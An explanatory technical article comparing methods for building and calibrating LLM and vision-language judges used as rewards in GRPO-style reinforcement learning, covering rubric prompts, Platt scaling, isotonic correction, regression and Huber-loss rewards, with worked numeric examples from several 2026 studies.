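*CogEvol* (Tu, Zhang-Li et al., 2026) trains models to turn a course brief into slides or an interactive web page. Part of the reward for a web page comes from a vision-language model that judges the page on six criteria, with 5 as the top score. When the prompt didn't define the score levels, so that the judge had no description of an ordinary page or a good one, the scores clustered at the top. The judge gave 91% of the larger model's pages full marks for scientific correctness.

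The researchers rewrote the prompts with a description for each level. They chose between versions based on the scores each one produced on a held-out set of pages, rather than how sensible the wording seemed. The table gives the judge's scores under the old and new prompts. It covers 500 pages from each of two models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, before any reinforcement learning.

| Criterion | Mean, 4 billion | Mean, 27 billion | Gap between models | Share of 4s and 5s, 27 billion |
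| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | 2.86 → 2.00 | 3.84 → 2.92 | 0.98 → 0.92 | 59% → 29% |
| Readability | 4.12 → 2.94 | 4.19 → 3.30 | 0.07 → 0.36 | 84% → 41% |
| Aesthetics | 3.62 → 2.17 | 4.49 → 3.28 | 0.87 → 1.11 | 92% → 47% |
| Following the brief | 3.37 → 2.54 | 4.60 → 3.52 | 1.23 → 0.98 | 94% → 52% |
| Teaching value | 2.81 → 2.18 | 4.24 → 3.49 | 1.43 → 1.31 | 89% → 59% |
| Scientific correctness | 4.20 → 2.37 | 4.88 → 3.54 | 0.68 → 1.17 | 97% → 65% |

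Lower averages alone would not help training, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The new prompts help only if they separate pages that used to get the same score. The gap between the two models' scores roughly indicates whether they do. It widened on readability, aesthetics and scientific correctness, where most pages from both models had scored 4 or 5. It narrowed on the other three criteria, where the smaller model's scores already had room to spread.

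Human ratings give more direct evidence. A rater who could not see the rewards scored 128 pages from 0 to 5. The new prompts raised the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores from 0.672 to 0.741. This correlation compares only the order of the pages, so a uniform drop in the scores would have left it unchanged. The new prompts therefore reordered some pages. With an older model as the judge, the same change raised the correlation less, from 0.687 to 0.716.

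These gains may overstate the benefit for training. The researchers also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate prompts for the judge, which tends to inflate the chosen prompt's measured agreement. The 128 pages also come from two models, each of which wrote eight pages for each of eight prompts. A judge can improve its correlation on this set by distinguishing the weaker model's pages from the stronger model's, but GRPO compares only the eight pages that one model wrote for one prompt. The researchers don't report the correlation within those groups.

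The scores are still much higher than the rater's. With both put on a scale from 0 to 1, the full reward averages 0.54 on these pages and the human ratings average 0.25. So the new descriptions improved the ranking without calibrating the judge in the strict sense. That offset doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts each group's mean reward, but it does affect which pages pass a rule that keeps every page above 0.5.

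The scores are also noisy. When the researchers scored another 500 pages three times each, only 56% got the same mark for scientific correctness every time. For slides, they add a small random amount to the advantages so that a group with tied scores still produces a nonzero gradient, but the direction of the resulting update is random. Better descriptions of the score levels can break such ties using information about the slides.

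The researchers then trained policies with GRPO, using the new prompts as part of the reward. Their controlled comparison changed a different part of the reward, an automated test of whether a page's buttons and sliders work, so no run isolates the effect of the descriptions. They keep the prompts confidential, so other developers can copy the procedure but not the wording. The procedure needs few trusted scores. The researchers used the 128 human ratings to check the judge and put none of them in its prompt.

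### Showing the judge one scored example

A developer could instead show the judge a response with its score and let it infer the scale. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using 1,753 items from RewardBench 2. Each item has one correct response and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scores each response separately from 1 to 10, and it gets an item right only if it scores the correct response above the other three. Ties count as errors, and they occurred on 20.4% of the items when the judge was called once per response.

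For each item, the researchers picked another item at random and had GPT-5.4 score one of that second item's responses. They put the second item's query, the response and its score in the prompt for all four candidates. The "high" variant showed a correct response, the "low" variant showed an incorrect one, and "both" showed one of each. These three variants used examples from the same category as the original item, such as mathematics or safety, while a fourth used an example from a different category.

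| | No example | Low | Both | High | Different category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call per response | 71.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Average of eight calls | 81.5% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The gains from adding examples are small. With one call, the best variant adds 2.1 points, about the same as the baseline's margin of error (±2.1 points). Averaging eight calls without any example adds 9.8 points and cuts ties to 4.5%. Adding examples to the eight-call average changes accuracy by between −0.5 and 0.2 points.

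Lail and Markham give a cost for only one of these variants, "low" with eight calls. It costs 5.6 times as much as the baseline, compared with 5.0 times for eight calls alone, so the extra 0.2 points cost 12% more. A single sentence about what matters in the category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised accuracy more and cost less. Accuracy reached 74.7% with one call, at 1.1 times the baseline cost, and 83.6% with eight, at 5.3 times.

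The inserted score comes from the same model that does the judging, so it isn't a trusted score. If GPT-5.4 scores everything a point too high, the example's score is also a point too high and confirms the error. The labels "high" and "low" refer to whether the benchmark counts the response as correct, but the judge sees only GPT-5.4's score, not the label, and a "low" example could have a score of 8. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how an expert's score in the prompt would affect the judge.

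Accuracy on RewardBench 2 is also a poor test of a judge's scale. It depends only on the order of four responses to one query, so it doesn't measure whether an example makes scores comparable across queries. The researchers trained no policy on these judges, but their use of the same example for all four candidates would matter in GRPO training. If that example shifted all four scores equally, the shift would cancel. With a different example for each output, the shifts could differ and add noise within the group.

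### Why exact matches make a poor training target

Training can change a judge more than a prompt can, but it needs a reward for the judge itself. Reinforcement learning on maths problems usually gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this suits numeric scores badly, because if the true score is 5, a judge that answers 4 gets the same reward as one that answers 1.

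Suppose the trusted score is 5 and a group of four judgments is 4, 4, 3 and 1. If only an exact match earns a reward, all four rewards are 0 and the judge learns nothing from the example. Using the negative squared error as the reward gives −1, −1, −4 and −16, so judgments closer to the trusted score get higher rewards.

An all-or-nothing reward also has the wrong optimum when people disagree. Suppose four out of ten experts would score a response 2, three would score it 4 and three 5. The judge learns to output 2, because that score is most likely to match a randomly chosen expert's. The average, 3.5, minimizes the expected squared error.

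*REAL* calculates the judge's score by averaging the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each after writing its reasoning, instead of using the single digit the judge writes. Suppose the true score is 5. If one line of reasoning leads to a probability of 0.7 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the predicted score is 4.3 and the squared error is 0.49. If another leads to 0.7 for a 1 and 0.3 for a 5, the prediction is 2.2 and the squared error is 7.84. An all-or-nothing reward would be the same on average for both, because each has a 30% chance of producing the 5.

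This reward depends on the judge's own probabilities, so the usual update rule, which treats the reward as fixed, is incomplete. The correct gradient has two parts. The first makes reasoning that leads to smaller errors more probable, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The second adjusts the digit probabilities directly, using the derivative of the squared error with respect to each one. An additional term, with an adjustable weight, rewards the judge for putting probability on the exact target.

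Zhang and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned judge in two ways, once with the all-or-nothing reward and once with their own. The judge's correlation with the reference scores collapsed under the all-or-nothing reward. With their reward, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge gained 8.4 points of Pearson correlation and 7.2 of Spearman correlation over a judge trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

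They also prove that the prediction with the smallest squared error has the highest possible Pearson correlation. The converse is false, because correlation ignores offset and scale. If an otherwise perfect judge scores every item one point too high, its squared error is one on each item, but its correlation is still perfect. The training objective therefore penalizes scores at the wrong absolute level, but the reported gains can't show whether the judge learned the right one. The method also needs many labels, since every training example requires a target score.

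### A reward for both ranking and level

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) combined numeric targets with preferences in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. Their company, Gnani.AI, develops a language model for English and eight Indian languages. In an unreleased branch of that work, they trained a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters to judge responses to open-ended tasks. The judge reads two responses, reasons about them, and returns a helpfulness score for each and a ranking without ties.

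The judge's own reward has these terms:

- 4 points if the ranking favours the right response;
- minus 1.2 × H(ranking error), where H has a threshold of 1.5;
- minus 0.6 × H(score error) for each of the two responses, where H has a threshold of 1;
- minus 0.5 if the scores contradict the ranking.

H is the Huber loss. For an error d whose size is at most the threshold δ, the loss is d²/2, half the squared error. Beyond the threshold it grows linearly, as δ × (|d| − δ/2). With a threshold of 1, an error of 4 gives a loss of 3.5, compared with 16 under squared error, so one badly wrong target has less influence.

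The technical report gives neither the range of the scores nor the source of the targets, so the numbers in this example are invented. The ranking runs from 1 (first response much better) to 6 (second much better). The target scores are 4 and 2, and the target ranking is 2. The judge returns scores of 5 and 4 and a ranking of 3. It favours the right response, which earns 4 points. The ranking is off by 1, so H is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.6. The scores are off by 1 and 2, so their H values are 0.5 and 1.5, and the penalty is 0.6 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.2. The scores agree with the ranking, so the total is 4 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 2.2.

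The next table compares that judgment with two worse ones for the same pair.

| | Scores 5 and 4, ranking 3 | Scores 4 and 5, ranking 3 | Scores 2 and 4, ranking 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right side | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ranking error | −0.6 | −0.6 | −4.05 |
| Score errors | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Contradiction | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.2 | 1.4 | −5.85 |

The score terms train the judge to get the absolute level of its scores right. If a judge with otherwise perfect answers adds one point to both helpfulness scores, its ranking is still correct, but it loses 0.6. A preference loss would not penalize this shift.

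Raj and colleagues limit the reward for a readable verdict to between −6 and 4, and give −8 to one that software can't parse, so a wrong verdict always scores higher than an unreadable one. A final adjustment, computed over the whole batch, pushes the judge to use each ranking about as often as the targets do. It reduced the distance between the judge's distribution of rankings and the targets' from 0.327 to 0.083, on a measure where 0 means identical, without lowering accuracy.

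### Why the advantages were not divided

In 78% of the groups, every sampled judgment favoured the same response. The 4-point ranking reward is then the same for every judgment in the group and cancels out. The judge can learn from these groups only through the calibration terms, which is one reason to include them.

This is also why the researchers, as in Dr. GRPO, subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation. Suppose four judgments in one group all favour the right response and get rewards of 3.9, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.8. In another group, two judgments are right and get 3.9, while two are wrong and get −2.1. With the division, both groups would have advantages of 1 and −1, so a 0.1-point difference in calibration would affect the judge's training as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong judgment. Without it, the second group's advantages are 60 times as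 large as the first's.

*REAL* divides by the standard deviation and then limits the result to between −1 and 1. Its reward has no large bonus for correctness that calibration could outweigh. The division affects only the update to the reasoning, while the direct update to the digit probabilities still grows with the error.

### What the Indic judge learned from, and what it taught

The Indic judge was trained on 262,834 examples, with each pair shown in both orders. Of these, 72.4% came from the Indic data, where Gemini Flash, a stronger model, labelled the preferences on a seven-point scale. The researchers haven't checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak the languages.

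The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better response, while a 235-billion-parameter judge scored 87.3. Most of the lead comes from the hard items, where the worse response has the better style. As with the scored examples, this test checks how the judge ranks responses, not whether its scores are too high or too low.

The researchers then trained a policy on the judge. The policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, and the judge compared each with its neighbours in a ring, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for all pairs. The policy gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge. It lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that ask for a short answer copied from a passage, mostly because it now put the answer in a sentence. No run omitted the calibration terms, so the gains and losses can't be attributed to them. The technical report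 also doesn't specify whether or how the helpfulness scores entered the policy's reward.

### When scores and preferences disagree

The penalty for contradiction applies to what the judge writes, but the training labels can also contradict each other. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge for videos of robots at work, using labels from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored each video from 1 to 5 for progress on the task and compared videos of the same task in pairs. It did the same for answers to questions about the videos. On 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label, the item that lost the comparison had the higher score, so training on both labels teaches the judge opposite rankings of the same pair.

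The researchers found that pairwise labels agree with people better than scores do, so they keep the comparisons and adjust the scores to fit them. They minimize the total squared change to the scores while requiring that the scores never decrease from the worst item to the best. This is isotonic regression, which can be solved in a single pass.

Take three videos that the comparisons put in the order A, B, C, from worst to best, with scores of 2, 5 and 3.

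1. Start with A, at 2.
2. Add B, at 5. The scores rise, so nothing changes.
3. Add C, at 3. This is lower than B, so replace both scores with their average, 4.
4. Check the new value against A. Since 4 is higher than 2, stop.

The corrected scores are 2, 4 and 4. The method rounds averages to the nearest whole number, with halves going up. Groups in this dataset have at most three items, so real cases are no larger than this example.

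The correction brings the rate of reversals in the training data to zero, partly because the researchers don't count equal scores as a reversal. C beat B in the comparison, but the two now have equal scores, so the scores no longer show which is better. With scores of 4, 5 and 1, all three items would end up at 3.

The method also doesn't change the overall level of the scores. Averaging preserves their total, which is 10 before and after in the example, so if a teacher scores every video a point too high, the scores stay a point too high, apart from rounding. Comparisons can correct the order within a group, but correcting the level requires other information.

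Wang and colleagues prove that, before rounding, the correction never moves a group's scores further from the true scores if the comparisons match the true order. In the example, if the true scores are 2, 3 and 5, the total squared error falls from 8 to 2. But GPT-5-mini's comparisons matched the human labels on only 81.65% of test pairs. If the comparison of B with C was wrong and the original scores were right, the correction made two accurate scores inaccurate.

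GPT-5-mini labelled all 181,692 training samples, and humans labelled the 7,030 test samples. Training samples whose scores were unchanged were used for supervised fine-tuning, together with GPT-5-mini's explanations. Those with edited scores were used in a later reinforcement learning stage, because the old explanation might no longer fit the new score.

Training on labels without reversals raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the scoring tasks to 74.49 out of 100, from 73.18 with the raw labels. Agreement between the judge's scores and its comparisons rose from 64.81% to 71.90%, so the two still disagreed on more than a quarter of the test pairs.

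The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the judge trained on raw labels had no reinforcement learning stage. Without that stage, the method's scoring accuracy was 72.49, slightly below that of the judge trained on raw labels. The extra stage accounts for the gain, and no run tested that stage with the uncorrected scores.

The researchers also used the judge to train a policy, a model that predicts a video of a robot carrying out an instruction. In 68 comparisons with videos from a policy trained with RoboReward, an earlier judge that had learned only from scores, three annotators preferred the new policy's videos about 69% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 80%. The two judges also differ in their training data as a whole, so the result favours the complete recipe but provides little evidence about the edited scores.

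## A judge calibrated once and then frozen

If a judge's score is the probability that an answer is correct, right-or-wrong labels are enough to correct scores that are generally too high or too low. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted such a correction once, on 1,024 labelled answers, and kept it fixed while a policy trained on the corrected scores. They used maths problems, so they could check the scores against an answer key at every step. The correction held up fairly well on ordinary problems and less well on hard ones. It is harder to tell how much it contributed to the policy's improvement.

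### Reading a probability from the judge

The judge is FxAI-DM, a 26-billion-parameter model that consists of a Qwen3.8 language model and an output layer. It takes a problem, a response, a question about the response and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. For the reward, the question is whether the response's final answer is correct, and the options are "correct" and "incorrect". The output layer was trained on general decision tasks, not on data for reward models.

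The comparison judge, or "softmax judge", uses the same Qwen model and prompt as the "decision judge" but lacks its special layer. An ordinary language model ends with a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt labels the options A and B, the probabilities of those two letters can serve as the verdict. The two judges therefore differ only in how the researchers read out the answer and in the training behind that readout.

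Both judges answer each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and each judge's score is the average of its two probabilities for "correct". Averaging matters more for the softmax judge, whose accuracy falls by 5.4 points without it on PPE, a reward-model benchmark. The decision judge loses at most 0.8 points on any benchmark tested.

### Two fitted numbers

The correction is Platt scaling, which has two parameters, a and b:

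r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose the values of a and b that made the labels most probable. The labelled answers came from PPE. They were attempts by four older models at problems from the MATH dataset, and 36% were correct. The trusted labels therefore record only whether an answer was right, and none of the labelled answers came from the policy being trained.

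For the decision judge, a is 1.036 and b is −0.556, so a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.36 and a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.71. For the softmax judge, a is 0.718 and b is −0.799, so a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.55. According to the paper's abstract, about a hundred labels are enough, but that number comes from separate tests on fixed data. The training runs used all 1,024 labels.

The correction is an increasing function of the score, so it preserves the judge's ranking. It can change the size of an update under the Dr. GRPO loss used here, but only slightly. For example, raw scores of 0.5 and 0.8 are 0.34 apart after the correction, instead of 0.30.

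### KL regularization and Bayes' rule

Agnihotri and Kapoor also give a theoretical reason for calibrating rewards, which is that it makes training with a KL penalty "a principled Bayesian update". They state this only briefly and cite Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, for the argument.

KL regularization means subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Write π(y) for the probability that the current policy gives to output y, and π0(y) for the starting policy's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π0(y)) over outputs drawn from the current policy. With a penalty weight β, training maximises

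J = average of [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π0(y))]

To find the best policy, rewrite r(y) as β × log(exp(r(y)/β)) and merge the two logarithms. This gives

J = −β × average of log[π(y) / (π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression in the denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives the distribution π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Then J = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*). Z doesn't depend on the current policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*.

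Bayes' rule has a similar form. Among the starting policy's outputs, the probability of y given that the output is correct is

P(y | correct) = π0(y) × P(correct | y) / P(correct)

The two formulas agree if exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to P(correct | y). Korbak and colleagues meet this condition by setting β to 1 and using log P(correct | y) as the reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same condition and shows that other values of β raise the probability to the power 1/β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof that the best policy is π* for any positive β.

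### Where the Bayesian reading fails here

Agnihotri and Kapoor use the probability itself as the reward, not its logarithm, and set β to 0.001. If two outputs start out equally likely and score 0.8 and 0.4, Bayes' rule would make the first twice as likely as the second, but their objective would make it exp(400) times as likely, which is more than 10^173. Even a score difference of 0.01, several times smaller than the judge's average calibration error, gives a factor of about 22,000.

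Changing β alone wouldn't solve the problem. The pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 would need a β of 0.58 to get the right ratio, while a pair with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 would need 0.14.

The plain answer key comes closer to a Bayesian update than the calibrated judge does. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that when the reward is 1 or 0 and β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the starting policy conditioned on being correct. Wrong outputs lose nearly all their probability, and correct ones keep their relative probabilities because they all get the same reward. The calibrated judge might score two correct solutions 0.95 and 0.90, and with β at 0.001 the best policy would almost never write the second one.

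Dymetman also warns that a real policy may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and that a smaller β would then push it toward a few correct outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise finds that weak regularization tends to make the target distribution concentrated. There was no sign of this narrowing after 100 steps. The share of test problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts rose from 85.2% to 88.4%.

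The Bayesian reading also needs a judge that can tell individual correct outputs from incorrect ones, which calibration in the usual sense doesn't guarantee. The recalibrated judge described earlier gave 0.6 to five outputs, three of them correct, and 0.2 to five others, one of them correct, so its ECE is zero. If all ten outputs are equally likely at first, multiplying each probability by its score and renormalising raises the share of correct outputs from 40% to 50%. Conditioning on actual correctness would raise it to 100%. The judge that gave 0.4 to every output is equally calibrated but would leave the policy unchanged.

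Last, the formula describes the policy at the end of a perfect optimisation, which 100 training steps don't reach. A version with log-probabilities and a β near 1 would be easy to build, but it would depend more on calibration for low scores, since scoring an output 0.02 instead of 0.01 would double its weight. None of the training runs tried it. The Bayesian argument is therefore mathematically sound but doesn't explain these results.

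### Training with hidden answer keys

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 of the harder MATH problems. In each of 100 steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers per run. Every run used the same settings and the same problems in the same order, and only the reward changed. Neither judge had access to the answer key. An automatic check compared each answer with the key and logged the result, but only the run meant to show what the key itself could achieve used that result in its reward.

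| Measured on each judge's own run | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Picks out the only correct answer of eight | 59.3% | 52.3% |

On the answers used for the fit, the ECEs had been 0.048 and 0.062. Moving to a new policy raised the decision judge's ECE by 0.026 and the softmax judge's by 0.079, even though both had the same labels. This is the paper's best evidence that a frozen correction can still work after the policy changes. Earlier work had mostly measured a judge's calibration on fixed benchmarks.

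Both judges gave rewards that were too low on average, but subtracting the group mean removes most of a constant shortfall, so changes in the shortfall matter more than its size. The decision judge's shortfall stayed within two points for the whole run, whereas the gap widened in Yang and colleagues' rubric experiments. An average could hide offsetting errors, such as rising scores for wrong answers and falling scores for right ones, so it is useful to also check how the judges ranked answers within a group. The decision judge ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than the softmax judge did in every kind of mixed group, from those with one correct answer to those with seven.

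Average answer length on the test set also rose from 837 to 1,056 tokens. The increase probably reflects better working, since the run trained on the answer key reached 1,049. Without that comparison, the longer answers would be a warning sign of a flaw in the learned judge.

### A better judge, and about the same policy

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the trained policies on 500 held-out MATH problems, with four answers to each, and on two sets of 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They graded all the answers using only the answer key.

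| Reward in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Decision judge | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% |

The random reward is an important control because some Qwen models improve at maths whatever the reward. Here it added almost nothing, and the decision judge beat it by 4.0 points on MATH500 (95% interval 2.1 to 6.1). The decision judge also matched the answer key to within about 1.7 points either way.

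Its 1.3-point lead over the softmax judge is uncertain. The interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and at step 50 the softmax judge was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. Grading the same checkpoint twice produced scores a point apart. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on simpler maths problems for 80 steps with two random seeds, and the Dr. GRPO runs finished at 52.9% and 54.4%. A difference that large between seeds could account for the whole lead. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't claim that either judge trains a better policy, and say that determining which does would take three seeds for each judge.

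A judge with half the calibration error made so little difference because it can rank correct answers above wrong ones only in groups that contain both. In 57% of the 3,200 groups in a run, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left only about 1,400 groups where the better judge could have an advantage.

This also happens outside the experiment. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, eight answers all get the same verdict with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 66% at 95%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* reports an average of 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates.

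The judges still produce a small training signal in these groups, where an answer key would produce none. Eight correct answers might get scores between 0.94 and 0.98, and the policy then moves slightly toward the higher-scoring ones, even though the differences have nothing to do with correctness. These updates stay small because the Dr. GRPO loss doesn't amplify such small differences, and that may be the most practical benefit of a calibrated scale here.

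Mixed groups also differ in how much they move the policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that, with a right-or-wrong reward and the Dr. GRPO loss, the update is proportional to k(8 − k)/64 when k of eight answers are correct. This gives 0.11 for one correct answer and 0.25 for an even split. Even a perfect ranking therefore moves the policy less than half as far in the groups where picking out the correct answer is hardest as it does in an evenly split group.

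Another reason not to credit the 1,024 labels with the policy's gain is that both judges had the same correction, Platt scaling, and no run used the decision judge's raw scores. Platt scaling preserves order, so the decision judge's better ranking must come from the readout and its training. This is consistent with the tests on fixed data, where the decision judge had a better Brier score on PPE with no labels than the softmax judge had with 1,600. The experiment supports using the decision judge as a reward, but its raw scores might have worked just as well.

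### When the problems get harder

A second set of runs used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these problems, grading against an answer key often gives every answer in a group a zero, so Agnihotri and Kapoor added partial credit. The judge reads the solution step by step and estimates where the first error is. If the judge is certain that the first error is in the seventh of ten steps, progress is 0.6, the share of steps before the error. The reward is r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress, where r is the probability that the answer is correct. With the same progress and an r of 0.2, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44.

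After 50 steps, the policy trained this way scored 74.1% on MATH500. A policy trained on the answer key scored 75.3%, and one trained on the answer key plus the judge's partial credit scored 75.7%. None of these differences is statistically significant. But the judge's calibration clearly got worse. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were, and its ECE rose to 0.11.

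Agnihotri and Kapoor trace this to the mix of correct and incorrect answers used to fit the correction, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose the judge's evidence is as strong as before but only 17% of answers are correct instead of 36%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of being correct by (0.17/0.83) / (0.36/0.64), or about 0.36, so a score of 0.5 should now be 0.27. On easier problems the score should instead be higher, so a single value of b can't suit both sets of problems. This would also explain why the rewards in the main experiment were too low.

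The paper proposes refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled hard answers. That should lower the average score, but it would not change the ranking of the answers, which had also got worse. The chance that a random correct answer outscored a random wrong one was 0.89, down from 0.956 in the main run. The paper also attributes the small margin between the average rewards for correct answers (0.73) and wrong ones (0.41) to overconfidence. But partial credit, which raises the reward for wrong answers by design, probably reduced that margin a lot. Recalibration alone seems unlikely to close the gap with the answer key.

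### Other subjects, bigger policies, longer runs

The correction fitted on MATH can also be applied to answers in other subjects. The table gives the ECE before and after the correction, on fixed answers from the same four older models.

| Subject | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
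| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

Labels from one subject improve the decision judge in every other subject but make the softmax judge worse in all of them. The decision judge is still weak on code. Only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 before correction were correct, since a judge that doesn't run a program can miss the case that breaks it. Refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE to 0.090.

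All of these tasks have checkable answers, and the researchers trained policies only on maths. The judge was also about fifteen times the size of the policy, so much of the benefit may come from a strong model teaching a weak one. A policy as capable as its judge could make mistakes that the judge would miss. The 100-step training run was also short. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the trusted score didn't start falling until about step 240. Developers who expect such a decline can update the correction during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) pauses training at intervals to collect real outcomes for the outputs its judge rates most highly.

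### What a test on open-ended tasks would need

To estimate the probability that an essay or a piece of medical advice is good, someone first has to define "good." One option is a fixed standard, such as a physician's approval. Another is to call a response good if it beats a reference response. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues do this for harmlessness by comparing each response with a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they draw 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and use the 85th percentile of those responses' rewards as the threshold.

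People will disagree about how to rate a response. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. When agreement is that low, a calibrated score has to match the share of experts who would approve of the response, and checking the score requires several experts per response.

The 25,600 free verdicts per run would also be unavailable, so experts would have to label a sample of the policy's outputs at several points in training, and those labels would have to be kept out of the reward. A fairly small sample is enough to track just the average gap between reward and truth. With a Brier score of 0.077, as in the maths run, about 120 labelled outputs would be enough to measure the gap to within 0.05. With a Brier score of 0.2, which is more likely on a task where experts disagree, it would take about 310. Checking the ranking within groups would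 take more labels, because experts must label several responses to the same prompt.

The comparison should include a run trained on the same judge's uncorrected scores, to isolate what the labels contribute. It should also include a run with a random reward, and use several seeds. Experts should grade the final outputs without knowing which policy wrote each one. The runs should continue well past the point where the trusted score began to fall in earlier experiments.

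## Corrections fitted to the scores of an unchanged judge

Platt scaling can't change the order in which a judge ranks outputs, but a small fitted function with more inputs can. Those inputs might include several scores the judge gives the same output, the kind of step it is scoring, or the output's length.

### Seven scores for one attempt

SeekJudge, the judge that Wan and colleagues built for computer-operating agents, has to assess long series of screenshots. It condenses each step into a few lines of text, reads the resulting timeline, and asks questions about individual screenshots for up to eight rounds. A single model with 9 billion parameters does all of this. It then scores the attempt from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions:

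- goal infeasibility, the likelihood that the task is impossible in this environment;
- goal ambiguity, the vagueness of the instruction;
- exploration degree, how well the agent's exploration suited the task;
- path redundancy, the share of unnecessary steps;
- positive evidence reliability, how reliable the evidence of success is;
- negative evidence reliability, how reliable the evidence of failure is;
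- completion progress, how much of the goal the agent completed correctly.

A person scored about 20 attempts on dimensions such as progress and evidence of failure, and the researchers used those scores to tune the grading prompt. But the scores don't determine how much a 90 for progress should count against a 70 for evidence of failure. A regressor learns that weighting from the outcomes of many more attempts.

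### How the regressor combines them

The regressor is a set of 200 small decision trees. Each tree applies at most two yes-or-no tests, such as whether completion progress is above 80 and, if so, whether the evidence of failure is below 30. Depending on the results, it adds a small positive or negative amount to a running total. The training algorithm fits each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier trees, and a logistic function turns the final total into a score between 0 and 1.

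The researchers also require that the score never fall when one dimension improves and the others stay the same, so an attempt that is at least as good as another on every dimension scores at least as high. When each attempt is better on some dimension, the regressor can learn the order from the labels. Suppose attempt A has 90 for progress and 70 for evidence of failure, while B has 80 and 10. A ranks first on progress alone. If attempts like A mostly failed in the labelled data, the regressor can rank B first, which no increasing function of progress alone could do. But if the judge rates a failed attempt above a successful one on every dimension, the regressor cannot rank the successful one higher.

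Strong regularisation limits memorisation. For example, a minimum child weight of 10 means each branch of a tree must contain at least 40 training examples if they all have equal weight.

The researchers compare the score with a threshold of 0.374 to get a verdict of success or failure. They chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the share of successes that pass minus the share of failures that pass. For a perfectly calibrated score, the best threshold by this measure equals the share of successes in the data, so a threshold below 0.5 doesn't by itself make the judge lenient.

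### Two fits with different labels

Wan and colleagues fitted the regressor twice. The offline fit, for evaluating the judge on fixed data, used verdicts from three benchmarks. People supplied the verdicts for AgentRewardBench and CUAStepBench (278 attempts). The verdicts for OmniGUIRewardBench (about 1,000 attempts) came from rule-based programs that check the state of the application.

The researchers fitted the correction for reinforcement learning to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policy on tasks from the training environment, using verdicts from the environment's rules and no human labels. They froze the correction before training began.

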